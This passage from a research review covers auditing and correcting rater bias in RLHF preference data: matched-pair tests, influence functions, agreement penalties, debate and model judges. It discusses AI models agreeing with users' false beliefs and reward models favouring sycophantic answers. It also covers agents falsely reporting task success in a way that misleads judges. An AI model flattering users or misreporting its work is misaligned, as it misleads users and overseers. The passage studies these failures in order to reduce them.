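The control for correctness is also imperfect, which could bias the estimate in either direction. If familiar wording makes an answer seem more correct, the correctness scores already include some of the preference for typical answers, and controlling for them hides it. But if, among answers with the same score, the more correct ones also tend to be more typical, the estimated effect of typicality will include the effect of that difference in correctness.

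Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets, though they did not control for correctness. The preferred answer was the more typical one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. These figures don't reflect only human preferences, because GPT-4 labelled one dataset and another mixed human and model labels.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates the weight on typicality from a regression that uses an answer's average log-probability per token, but then puts that weight into a formula for the effect of training that uses the total log-probability. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a weight of 0.57 on the total would raise every answer's starting probability to the power of 6.7, and the model would nearly always give its most typical answer. For answers of 100 tokens, though, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals only 0.0057 on the total, and the power is about 1.06. The evidence that raters prefer typical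 answers is much stronger than the evidence for how far that preference would narrow a model's answers.

### Searching for traits that nobody suspected

The tests so far require the auditor to suspect a particular bias in advance. An auditor who tests only for length and flattery won't discover that her raters dislike answers about the environment.

Movva and colleagues automated the search. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complex data with a few simple features at a time. It learned 32 features, each a recurring difference between answers, and about four were active in a typical pair. For each feature, a language model read five strong examples and described what distinguished the answers. A second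 model used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded descriptions whose labels didn't match the feature. They then regressed raters' choices on the remaining features, controlling for length.

They applied this to seven datasets. The table gives some of the larger effects, as changes in the predicted chance of winning.

| Dataset | Trait | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
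| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

An auditor might not have thought to look for the refusal result. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that most of the refusals were proper responses to toxic requests and that users had chosen the answer that complied. The result on uncertainty fits what Hosking and colleagues found about cautious wording.

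The method can also reveal a gap in the answer pairs before anyone pays for ratings, because its first two steps don't use raters' choices. If both answers in every pair agree with the user, the labels can't show whether raters like agreement. Annotators for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, got the same instructions, but the answers they compared varied in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers reflecting different values, so they differed in content but hardly at all in style. That may partly explain why its raters leaned so little toward agreement.

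The features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so much of the raters' behaviour remains unexplained. The features also capture little about whether answers are true, because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness and the researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Testing many traits also produces false positives. If raters cared about none of 32 traits, tests at the 5% level would still flag one or two on average. The results are best treated as hypotheses to test on fresh matched pairs.

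A simpler approach is to ask a language model to explain each rater's choice. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons, and 21 broad categories covered more than 89% of them. The most common were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. Fifty people then picked the most likely reason for some of the choices from a list, and they chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time.

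This method has a serious weakness as a test for skew, because it collects reasons that sound respectable. The seven most common categories are all virtues, and none reflects the dislike of refusals that Movva and colleagues found to be the largest effect in data from the same site. The human check doesn't help, because those 50 people were also guessing at strangers' motives. If a rater chose an answer because it flattered her, both the method and the human checkers are unlikely to give flattery as the reason.

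How many traits has a search missed? Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimate this with a method that biologists use to count fish. If most of the fish in a second catch already carry tags from the first, the lake probably holds few others. In the same way, if the last round of a search proposes mostly traits that earlier rounds had found, few remain. Suppose 20% of the last round's proposals were new, and they improved the prediction of people's choices by 1 percentage point. The traits still missing should then add at most about

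$$1 \times \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.25 \text{ points}$$

The estimate assumes that searches tend to find important traits first. The researchers add an allowance for traits that are important but rare. An auditor should take this allowance seriously, because a lean that appears only in medical questions could be such a trait.

### Tracing the labels responsible

Knowing that a dataset has a lean doesn't identify the labels that cause it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for individual labels. Their method needs a trained reward model, access to its parameters and a small set of comparisons that the auditor trusts. An influence function estimates how the model's error on the trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

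$$\text{influence}_i = -\,g_{\text{trusted}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

The two $g$ terms are gradients, one for the trusted set and one for label $i$. They measure how the error changes as the model's parameters change. The matrix $H$ adjusts for how sensitive the training error is to each parameter. A positive result means that the label makes the model worse on the trusted set. This calculation replaces retraining the model once without each label, which would take too much compute.

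The researchers tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH (also called HH-RLHF). In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Given a random flipped label and a random untouched one, the method ranked the flipped label as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. It did better than several alternatives, including asking GPT-4o which answer was more helpful.

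Those figures sound better than they would feel to someone reviewing the flagged labels. To catch 80% of the labels planted for length, the method also had to flag about 34% of the untouched ones. Out of 15,000 labels, that makes about 790 planted labels among 5,500 flags, or one in seven. For sycophancy it is about one in sixteen, when picking labels at random would find one in twenty-four. (Some of the untouched labels were probably biased to begin with, so not every false alarm is really false.)

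The top of the ranking is more useful. Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original data, with nothing planted, and had people review the 100 labels it ranked as most harmful. They used a trusted set meant to expose length bias.

| | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the method can find questionable labels in real data. This doesn't show that length caused the 47 errors, because the reviewers recorded only whether they disagreed with the label. They also had no reference answers and gave their own opinion of which answer was more helpful.

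The larger risk is that the trusted set is itself biased. For length, it consisted of 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was the shorter one. That set favors brevity, and the method flags labels that conflict with it. In the same way, a trusted set that favored brusque answers would lead an auditor to flag raters for preferring kind ones. When the researchers reversed more flagged labels than they had planted, the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better rose from 58.5% with clean data to 64.1%, while its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better fell from 41.8% to 38.1%.

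The trusted set can be small, since 50 comparisons were enough, but it has to resemble the training data. When it came from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

### Comparing the conditions in which people rate

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for skew caused by raters' working conditions, but it has no results yet. The paper distinguishes a *rater state shift*, a lasting change in a rater's condition while she works, from a *rater state confound*, in which that change affects her labels. A rater can be exhausted and still judge well, so evidence of bad working conditions isn't evidence of biased data.

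The paper suggests two ways distress might reach the ratings. Workers may move between labelling harmful content and comparing chatbot answers, and carry the strain of the first job into the second. Or the answers they compare may be distressing. Most of the public evidence on psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, so it remains largely an assumption that people who compare answers are under similar strain.

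The best test would be an experiment in which the company randomly assigns the same matched pairs to the start or end of a shift, or to raters with and without a recent break, and compares the win rates. Random assignment is important because, in existing records, late-night ratings may differ from morning ones because different people work at night or difficult tasks pile up. The company can lighten the load for half the raters, so it doesn't need to distress anyone on purpose.

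Knowing the conditions behind each label also makes a skew far easier to detect. In the paper's invented example, a 53% preference comes entirely from stress in a fifth of the ratings. Detecting it in the pooled data takes about 2,200 independent labels. Comparing stressed raters (65%) with unstressed raters (50%) takes about 170 labels in each group. If stress shifted the affected group by only 3 points, the comparison would take about 4,400 in each.

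Testing for skew would require companies to keep more detailed records than they publish. Preference datasets often include the time of each label and sometimes an identifier for the rater, but rarely the rater's workload, breaks or what they had seen earlier that day. The authors therefore also propose looking for traces of skew in public models, such as replies that immediately validate the user's feelings before offering any advice. This is much weaker evidence, because a company might have asked for that style. The authors make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

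The same experiment works for conditions other than stress. A company that praises its model in the instructions could remove the praise for half of its raters and see whether their choices change. This would test the effect of raters' beliefs about the AI, which Dandekar and colleagues described.

### Telling a skew from a valid preference

All of these tests except the first can show that raters favour a trait without showing that they are wrong to. For example, annotators in Community Alignment disliked answers that mentioned sustainability, but they were sensibly rejecting irrelevant advice. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the answers had usually brought up eco-friendly options when nobody had asked. Political bias is an unlikely explanation because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

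A reward model trained on those valid choices could still learn to mark down sustainability when a user asks about it, if the trait is irrelevant in nearly all of the data. An auditor can check for this by splitting the pairs according to whether the request makes the trait relevant. If the raters' dislike disappears when users ask for green options, they were judging relevance. If too few users asked for the auditor to tell, the developer needs to collect some pairs where they did.

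Spangher and colleagues screen traits more formally. They check whether a trait reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it, or merely accompanies another trait, as when first-person stories do well because they belong to a popular genre. They then use a language model to judge whether the trait is a real mark of quality. The first two checks are sound practice for any audit, but the third relies on a model that has its own biases.

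A preference that nobody can explain also isn't necessarily bias. Spangher and colleagues studied millions of real decisions about human work, such as which papers won prizes and which jokes got votes. Written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the shared preference that their fullest model could predict in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. People seem to agree about some qualities that they can't easily describe. The decisions weren't ratings of chatbot answers, though, and the researchers don't claim that the unexplained part is all genuine taste.

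Evaluators and the company that uses their choices can sometimes reasonably disagree. The Chatbot Arena users who voted against refusals got what they wanted, and no fact proves them mistaken. But if a developer wants its model to refuse those requests, the dataset is still skewed against that goal.

For answers that mix fact and tone, the auditor can show half of the raters the verified facts beside each pair and leave the other half to judge as usual. If only the uninformed raters choose false answers that agree with the user, they chose them because they didn't know the answers were false. If the informed raters also choose them because they are kinder, better information won't change the ratings, and the company has to decide whether it wants to reward that kindness.

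## How to reduce the skew and keep the accuracy

If an audit finds that raters approve too many false answers that agree with the user, the developer can change how it collects ratings, correct existing ratings, adjust the reward model's scores, or choose a training procedure that allows for human error. A good correction keeps what the raters know, just as subtracting 4 from each of the over-optimistic analyst's forecasts keeps what the analyst knows. But a developer rarely knows a bias that precisely, and overcorrecting creates a bias in the opposite direction.

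### Pay that rewards the truth

*Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker, 2018) models a firm in which sales staff forecast demand and another department orders the stock. The researchers added a penalty for forecast errors to the sales staff's pay and ran laboratory experiments. The University of Cologne reports that such penalties produced truthful, unbiased forecasts and worked best when the penalty was larger for forecasting too high than for forecasting too low.

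A simplified example shows why. Suppose each unit that a salesperson adds to her forecast brings her an expected $1 in extra bonus, because more stock means more sales. She also pays a penalty for every unit by which she turns out too high or too low. She gains by raising her forecast until the expected penalty on the next unit reaches $1:

$$F \times \text{penalty for too high} - (1 - F) \times \text{penalty for too low} = 1$$

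$F$ is the probability that demand falls below her forecast. If both penalties are $2, $F$ is 75%, so she still inflates her forecast. If the penalties are $3 for a forecast that is too high and $1 for one that is too low, $F$ is 50%, and her forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low.

Scheele's thesis (2017) describes a pharmaceutical company whose forecasts for four products were 16.2% too high on average over 48 months. The forecasts still rose and fell with demand, so they contained information worth keeping, although a model of purely self-interested staff predicts they would contain none.

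Rewarding all correct picks equally is a safer starting point than penalizing false agreements more heavily, because most paid raters earn nothing extra from a false agreement. If the penalty for a false agreement were twice the penalty for a false contradiction, a rater would do best to pick the agreeing answer only when she was more than two-thirds sure of it, and a neutral rater would start rejecting true answers.

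Bonuses for correct picks can be expensive, though. Suppose checking a pair takes a rater 18 extra minutes, worth $9 to her, and raises her chance of being right from 60% to 80%. If the company has reference answers for one pair in 20, hidden among the rest, it would have to offer at least $900 for each correct pick on those pairs to make checking worth her time. That averages $36 for every pair she judges. Paying her $9 per pair for the extra time and inspecting her notes would be cheaper.

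Bonuses also can't give raters knowledge they lack. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers even though a correct one earned them $15. If a bonus makes raters work longer but they approve as many false agreements as before, they probably lack expertise or good sources.

### Asking about facts and tone separately

A single choice between two answers combines judgments that a developer may want to weigh differently. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates such judgments in its labels for 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers. Annotators first decided whether the agent had completed its task and scored its efficiency only if it had, so an agent that failed efficiently couldn't pass.

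Raters of chatbot answers could similarly mark correctness first and tone second, and the developer could then decide how much a warm tone should count. This takes more time per answer, and Sun and colleagues did not compare it with a single overall mark. It also works only if the correctness marks are unbiased. When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers specifically about factual errors, the crowdworkers still missed more of them in assertive answers. A developer who separates the two questions should therefore use matched pairs to test whether confident wording still raises the correctness marks.

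### Raters who did not write the prompt

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that raters might favour agreement with a false belief because a supportive answer may feel kinder or because they may hold the same belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from strangers, who may not share the prompt writer's misconception.

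Replacing authors with strangers as raters would help least with the most popular misconceptions. Suppose authors and others who hold a misconception pick the answer that agrees with it 90% of the time, and everyone else picks that answer 30% of the time. Strangers will pick it 36% of the time if 10% of the population holds the misconception, but 78% of the time if 80% does. The change also wouldn't stop raters from picking the agreeing answer out of kindness.

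Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. The existing comparison between datasets is mixed, since Chatbot Arena's users leaned toward agreement more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did only when the stakes were high. Strangers also have to be paid, unlike users, and may not know what the user wanted. Before switching to strangers, a developer could have both groups judge the same few hundred pairs. If strangers approve as many false agreements as users do, the developer has no reason to pay them.

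### Correcting judgments with past outcomes

Forecasters have a standard remedy for a person whose errors follow a pattern. They fit a line that predicts past outcomes from her past forecasts, and then put her new forecasts through the same line. Suppose a planner forecast sales of 100, 200 and 300 units, and the company sold 80, 150 and 220. The line is

$$\text{corrected forecast} = 10 + 0.7 \times \text{her forecast}$$

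so her next forecast of 250 becomes 185. This removes both the mean bias and the regression bias that Fildes and colleagues distinguished in 2006. In the 2025 pooled analysis of six datasets, Fildes and colleagues report that a debiasing procedure applied to people's adjusted forecasts improved them.

Subtracting a forecaster's estimated average error improves her accuracy only if there are enough past outcomes to estimate her bias. If her errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ past outcomes are available, the correction removes the squared bias, $b^2$, from her MSE but adds about $\sigma^2/n$ because the estimate is uncertain. For the analyst with a bias of 4 and an error variance of 36, three outcomes are enough for the correction to help. If her bias were 0.5, she would need more than 144.

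The correction also works only if the bias stays the same. If the planner became perfectly accurate, the line would turn a correct forecast of 200 into 150. And if she discovered the correction and still wanted the company to plan for 250 units, she could enter 343 to offset it.

Ratings rarely have outcomes, so a developer has to use reference answers instead. Dana's 100 pairs, in which the user was right half the time, give these counts:

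| Dana's pick | Picked the true answer | Picked the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 48 | 18 |
| Contradicts the user | 32 | 2 |

An agreeing answer that Dana picks is true 73% of the time, and a contradicting answer she picks is true 94% of the time. The developer can replace her picks with these probabilities, so that an agreeing answer she picks gets 73% of a win and the other answer gets 27%. When the user is right, the agreeing answer now gets 70% of the credit on average instead of 96%. When the user is wrong, the contradicting answer gets 70% instead of 64%. True answers lead by about 0.85 points in both cases, so agreement no longer earns a bonus.

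The price is a weaker signal, since the lead for truth was 1.9 points before, but strong training can largely make up for that.

The even split between right and wrong users matters because labels based on ordinary conversations would build in the assumption that the user is usually right. If users in those conversations were right 90% of the time, Dana's agreeing picks would be true 96% of the time and her contradicting picks 64%. Using these accurate probabilities as labels would give the agreeing answer an average of 58% of the credit in pairs where it was false.

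The developer should hold back some reference answers to test the correction. If the corrected ratings lean toward contradiction on those answers, or toward agreement on one topic and contradiction on another, Dana's bias wasn't stable enough for a single correction to work.

### Retraining on matched examples

A reward model can be skewed even when its labels look sound, and more training examples may correct the skew. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons from Skywork in which neither answer had a particular trait, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add the trait and kept the original winner as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

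| Measured on matched pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the human majority, average of five traits | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Gap between models' and people's preference for the trait, average of five traits | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Disagreement on list-like structure | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Disagreement on sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% |

The correction reduced disagreement by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It hardly changed the models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, so their overall accuracy didn't noticeably fall.

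The two traits that got worse show the danger of assuming the direction of a bias. Before retraining, the reward models chose the sycophantic version less often than people did, and the list-like version about as often. Every new pair had the trait in the losing answer, so retraining lowered both preferences. The skew grew by four or five pairs in a hundred, so chance may explain part of the increase. A developer could instead add the trait to the winning answer in half of the new pairs, which would teach the model that the trait doesn't predict which answer wins. That seems safer, but it would need its own test.

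Matching human choices is also the wrong target if people share the bias. For sycophancy about facts, a developer should use a reference answer to decide the winner of each new pair.

### Why a shared lean is not an outlier

Some methods try to find bad labels automatically during training. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, present one called R³M, which adds a correction term $\delta_i$ for each label to the Bradley-Terry formula:

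$$P(\text{recorded winner beats loser}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} + \delta_i)}}$$

A large correction $\delta_i$ lets the model treat a strange label as a mistake without changing the answers' scores. To keep the model from treating every label this way, training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of correction. A label then gets a correction only if the reward model gave the recorded choice a probability below $1 - \lambda$, which is 10% when $\lambda$ is 0.9.

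Flagging labels that don't fit the reward model's predictions can catch a rater's misclick on an easy pair, but not a mistake that most raters make. Suppose 60% of raters pick the false answer in subtle pairs. The reward model learns to predict that answer, so the correct labels fit its predictions slightly worse than the false ones. If the method flagged any of these labels, it would flag the correct ones first.

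Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true scores if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Their bound on the error includes the fraction of labels that are bad. If 1,000 labels contain 30 bad ones and 100,000 contain 300, that fraction falls from 3% to 0.3%. But if raters like Dana wrongly favour agreement in 18% of pairs, the fraction stays at 18% however large the dataset is.

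The method may help beyond what the theorem covers. In simulated robot tasks, it outperformed standard training even when the simulated raters made the systematic error of giving too much weight to the end of each movement. It also adds almost no computation. But a low count of flagged labels isn't good evidence that raters don't share a directional bias.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to keep a skew from growing over repeated rounds of training, in which a model writes new answers and learns from automatic judgments of them. GPT-4o infers which features, such as clarity or a particular tone, explained the original human choices, and the method keeps the mix of those features constant in later rounds. On a standard chatbot benchmark, a model trained this way improved by about 2 points more than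 one trained by an ordinary repeated method. However, the method also preserves any skew already present in the human choices.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward. On prompts where the user believes something false, the developer subtracts a fixed amount, $\lambda$, from the score of every answer that agrees with that belief. $\lambda$ should be the smallest value that stops training from making agreement more common.

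Suppose a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree. Let $m_1$ be the average weight, $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, of agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average weight of correcting ones. Subtracting $\lambda$ from an agreeing answer's score multiplies its weight by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, so after ideal training

$$\text{share that agrees} = \frac{p\,m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{p\,m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta} + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

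This equals the original share $p$ when $m_1 e^{-\lambda/\beta} = m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda = \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

When every agreeing answer leads by 0.12 points, the formula gives an agreement penalty ($\lambda$) of exactly 0.12 points. In the earlier example with smooth and absurd agreeing answers, $\lambda$ is zero when the penalty weight ($\beta$) is 10 and 0.39 points when $\beta$ is 0.1. A developer who changes $\beta$ therefore has to recalculate $\lambda$.

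Shapira and colleagues also prove that this is the smallest possible change to the trained model. Let $D$ be the measure of distance that the drift penalty uses, and let $q$ be any model that agrees with false beliefs at a rate $p_q$. Then

$$D(q, \text{ordinary}) = D(q, \text{penalised}) + D(\text{penalised}, \text{ordinary}) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}(p - p_q)$$

"Ordinary" refers to the model trained without the agreement penalty. If $q$ agrees no more often than the starting model did, no term on the right is negative, so $q$ can't be closer to the ordinary model than the penalised model is. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but not the relative probabilities within each group, so the model keeps whatever else training taught it about writing good answers.

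The proof covers ideal training, and the paper doesn't test the penalty in practice. It does cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so if the starting model agrees with 20% of false beliefs, the trained model will too.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This single penalty keeps the average rate of agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. With either kind of penalty, the developer has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will also teach the model to contradict users who are right.

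The hardest requirement is a detector that reliably identifies agreement with the user. Suppose 20% of answers agree, the reward scores each of them 0.5 points above the other answers, and the detector misses one in ten, perhaps because they accept the user's premise without saying so. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.5 points on detected agreement, ideal training would raise true agreement to about 80% of answers, nearly all of it in the form the detector misses. The detector would flag less than 5% of answers. If the lead and the penalty were both 0.12 points, true agreement would rise only to 23.5%, because the reward would favour the missed answers less strongly. The warning sign is that the detector flags fewer answers while people who check the same answers find more agreement.

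### Debate that allows for human error

Debate is a more ambitious approach that changes what people judge. Two AI systems argue about a claim too complicated for a person to check, and people answer only the small questions the argument depends on. If people are consistently wrong about some of those questions, the dishonest side can base its case on their errors.

In their 2025 proposal for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Hilton and Irving assume that people are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that picks out up to a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions, and he can replace the human answer to any of them with any answer he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an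 argument that survives any such set of human errors.

For example, Alice might support a claim with three independent arguments, each resting on a different human judgment. If Bob can overturn only one judgment, she still wins, but she would lose if all three arguments rested on that judgment.

Much depends on which questions count toward $\varepsilon$. If it is 1% of a million ordinary questions, Bob can overturn 10,000 answers, which might include all 50 that a debate uses. A commenter similarly objected that Bob could reject everything relevant to the claim. The alternative is to count only the questions that trained debaters ask, but those may be strange, and people's accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of their accuracy on strange ones.

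Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also difficult. The discussion of the proposal suggests using slower, more expert teams to estimate how often people are wrong, or raising $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop producing useful answers and then lowering it a little. The second method finds roughly the largest $\varepsilon$ that keeps debates useful, which may give less protection than the developer needs. The proposal is theoretical so far, and it suits rare errors in unknown places better than a known bias. Dana approves 36% of false agreeing answers, and an $\varepsilon$ that large would let Bob defeat many true claims.

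### Telling the model who is judging it

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) leaves the biased feedback in place but describes the evaluator's bias in each training prompt. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. The hope is that the model will behave as if that evaluator were judging it.

The experiment used one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. The reward partly favoured agreement, and a label in the prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. Training used labels from 33% to 100%, and the test used 0%. Training with labels reduced the share of wrong answers that models accepted from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. Random labels brought no improvement, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

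The method is unreliable, though the average doesn't show it, because three of the nine training runs produced models that stayed sycophantic, like the original model. Harris and colleagues also used a trustworthy test at a low suggestibility level to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which a developer without reference answers couldn't do.

A second experiment used a model trained on political writing with a deliberate progressive or conservative slant. Describing the slant during training, then describing an unbiased evaluator afterwards, raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method recovered a little under half of the loss caused by the slanted data. The AI that graded the responses was also closely related to the one that wrote the training data.

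Labels are easy to add, but a developer has to know how biased each evaluator is, and the evaluators have to differ in their bias. If every evaluator leans toward agreement to the same degree, every label is the same and the model can't learn what a less biased evaluator would reward. Harris and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might ignore a description of an evaluator who doesn't exist. A developer can check for this by changing the label and seeing whether the model's answers change.

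### Replacing people with model judges

Shapira and colleagues argue that their results support using feedback from explicit rules or models, which might avoid human biases. But *OSReward* shows that model judges can also have a strong directional bias. Sun and colleagues asked 27 models to decide from screenshots and written records whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Human annotators had already established that 43% of the runs succeeded.

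Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two thirds of the judges' errors and was the most common error for every judge. Across all the models, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one. In the table, a false acceptance counts as +1 and a false rejection as −1.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | +0.02 |
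| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | +0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | +0.30 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet is much more lenient. On 284 especially hard runs, the best judge's accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same as if it had rejected every run.

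The judges relied heavily on the agents' accounts of their work. Removing the agents' written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that wrongly reported success could therefore mislead them. But removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, so it doesn't solve the problem.

A majority vote of three strong judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues had more success training smaller models on runs where strong judges almost unanimously agreed, with a second stage aimed at false claims of success. The larger model was 85.6% accurate, accepting 85.0% of successes and catching 86.2% of failures, so most of the leniency was gone. Choosing labels by agreement can still preserve mistakes that all the judges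 share.

Cost is the main attraction of model judges. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 10 cents per run, while human labelling took roughly 47 minutes per run. But the study doesn't show that people are less lenient than model judges, because its reference answers came from careful human review. The annotators also misjudged some of the hard runs at first.

On Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs of chatbot answers, three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Replacing those people with those models would have made the ratings favor sycophantic answers more. Newer models may do better, but a developer should test them on its own pairs before switching.

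### What to do about a given skew

Debate with an error allowance and evaluation-conditioned training are still research ideas. An auditor who has found a skew can work through the other options in this order:

1. Show some of the raters the verified facts, to separate mistakes from a real preference.
2. Test the reward model on the same pairs. If the raters are neutral and the reward model isn't, retrain it on matched examples with the trait on the winning side as often as the losing side.
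3. If the raters lean, give randomly chosen groups more time, better sources or a reward for correct picks, and adopt whichever change reduces the lean. If users are rating answers to their own prompts, have strangers judge a sample as well. When high ratings benefit the people who give them, change that incentive first.
4. For ratings that already exist, use reference answers to replace each pick with the probability that it is right. Estimate these probabilities separately for any topics on which the raters' error rates differ, and collect new ratings if the rates keep changing.
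5. If the reward still favours false agreement and the developer can identify users' false beliefs, add the agreement penalty. Have people who don't see the detector's results check a sample of the trained model's answers.
6. Use a model judge only for kinds of work where it makes fewer errors than the raters without a larger lean.

After each change, the auditor should measure false agreements and false contradictions separately on fresh pairs. If false agreements fall but false contradictions rise by as much, the change has replaced one kind of error with the other without improving accuracy. Confirming that the approval rate for false agreeing answers has fallen from 36% to 20% takes about 120 pairs with such answers before the change and 120 after it. Confirming a smaller fall, from 36% to 30%, takes about 960 each time.
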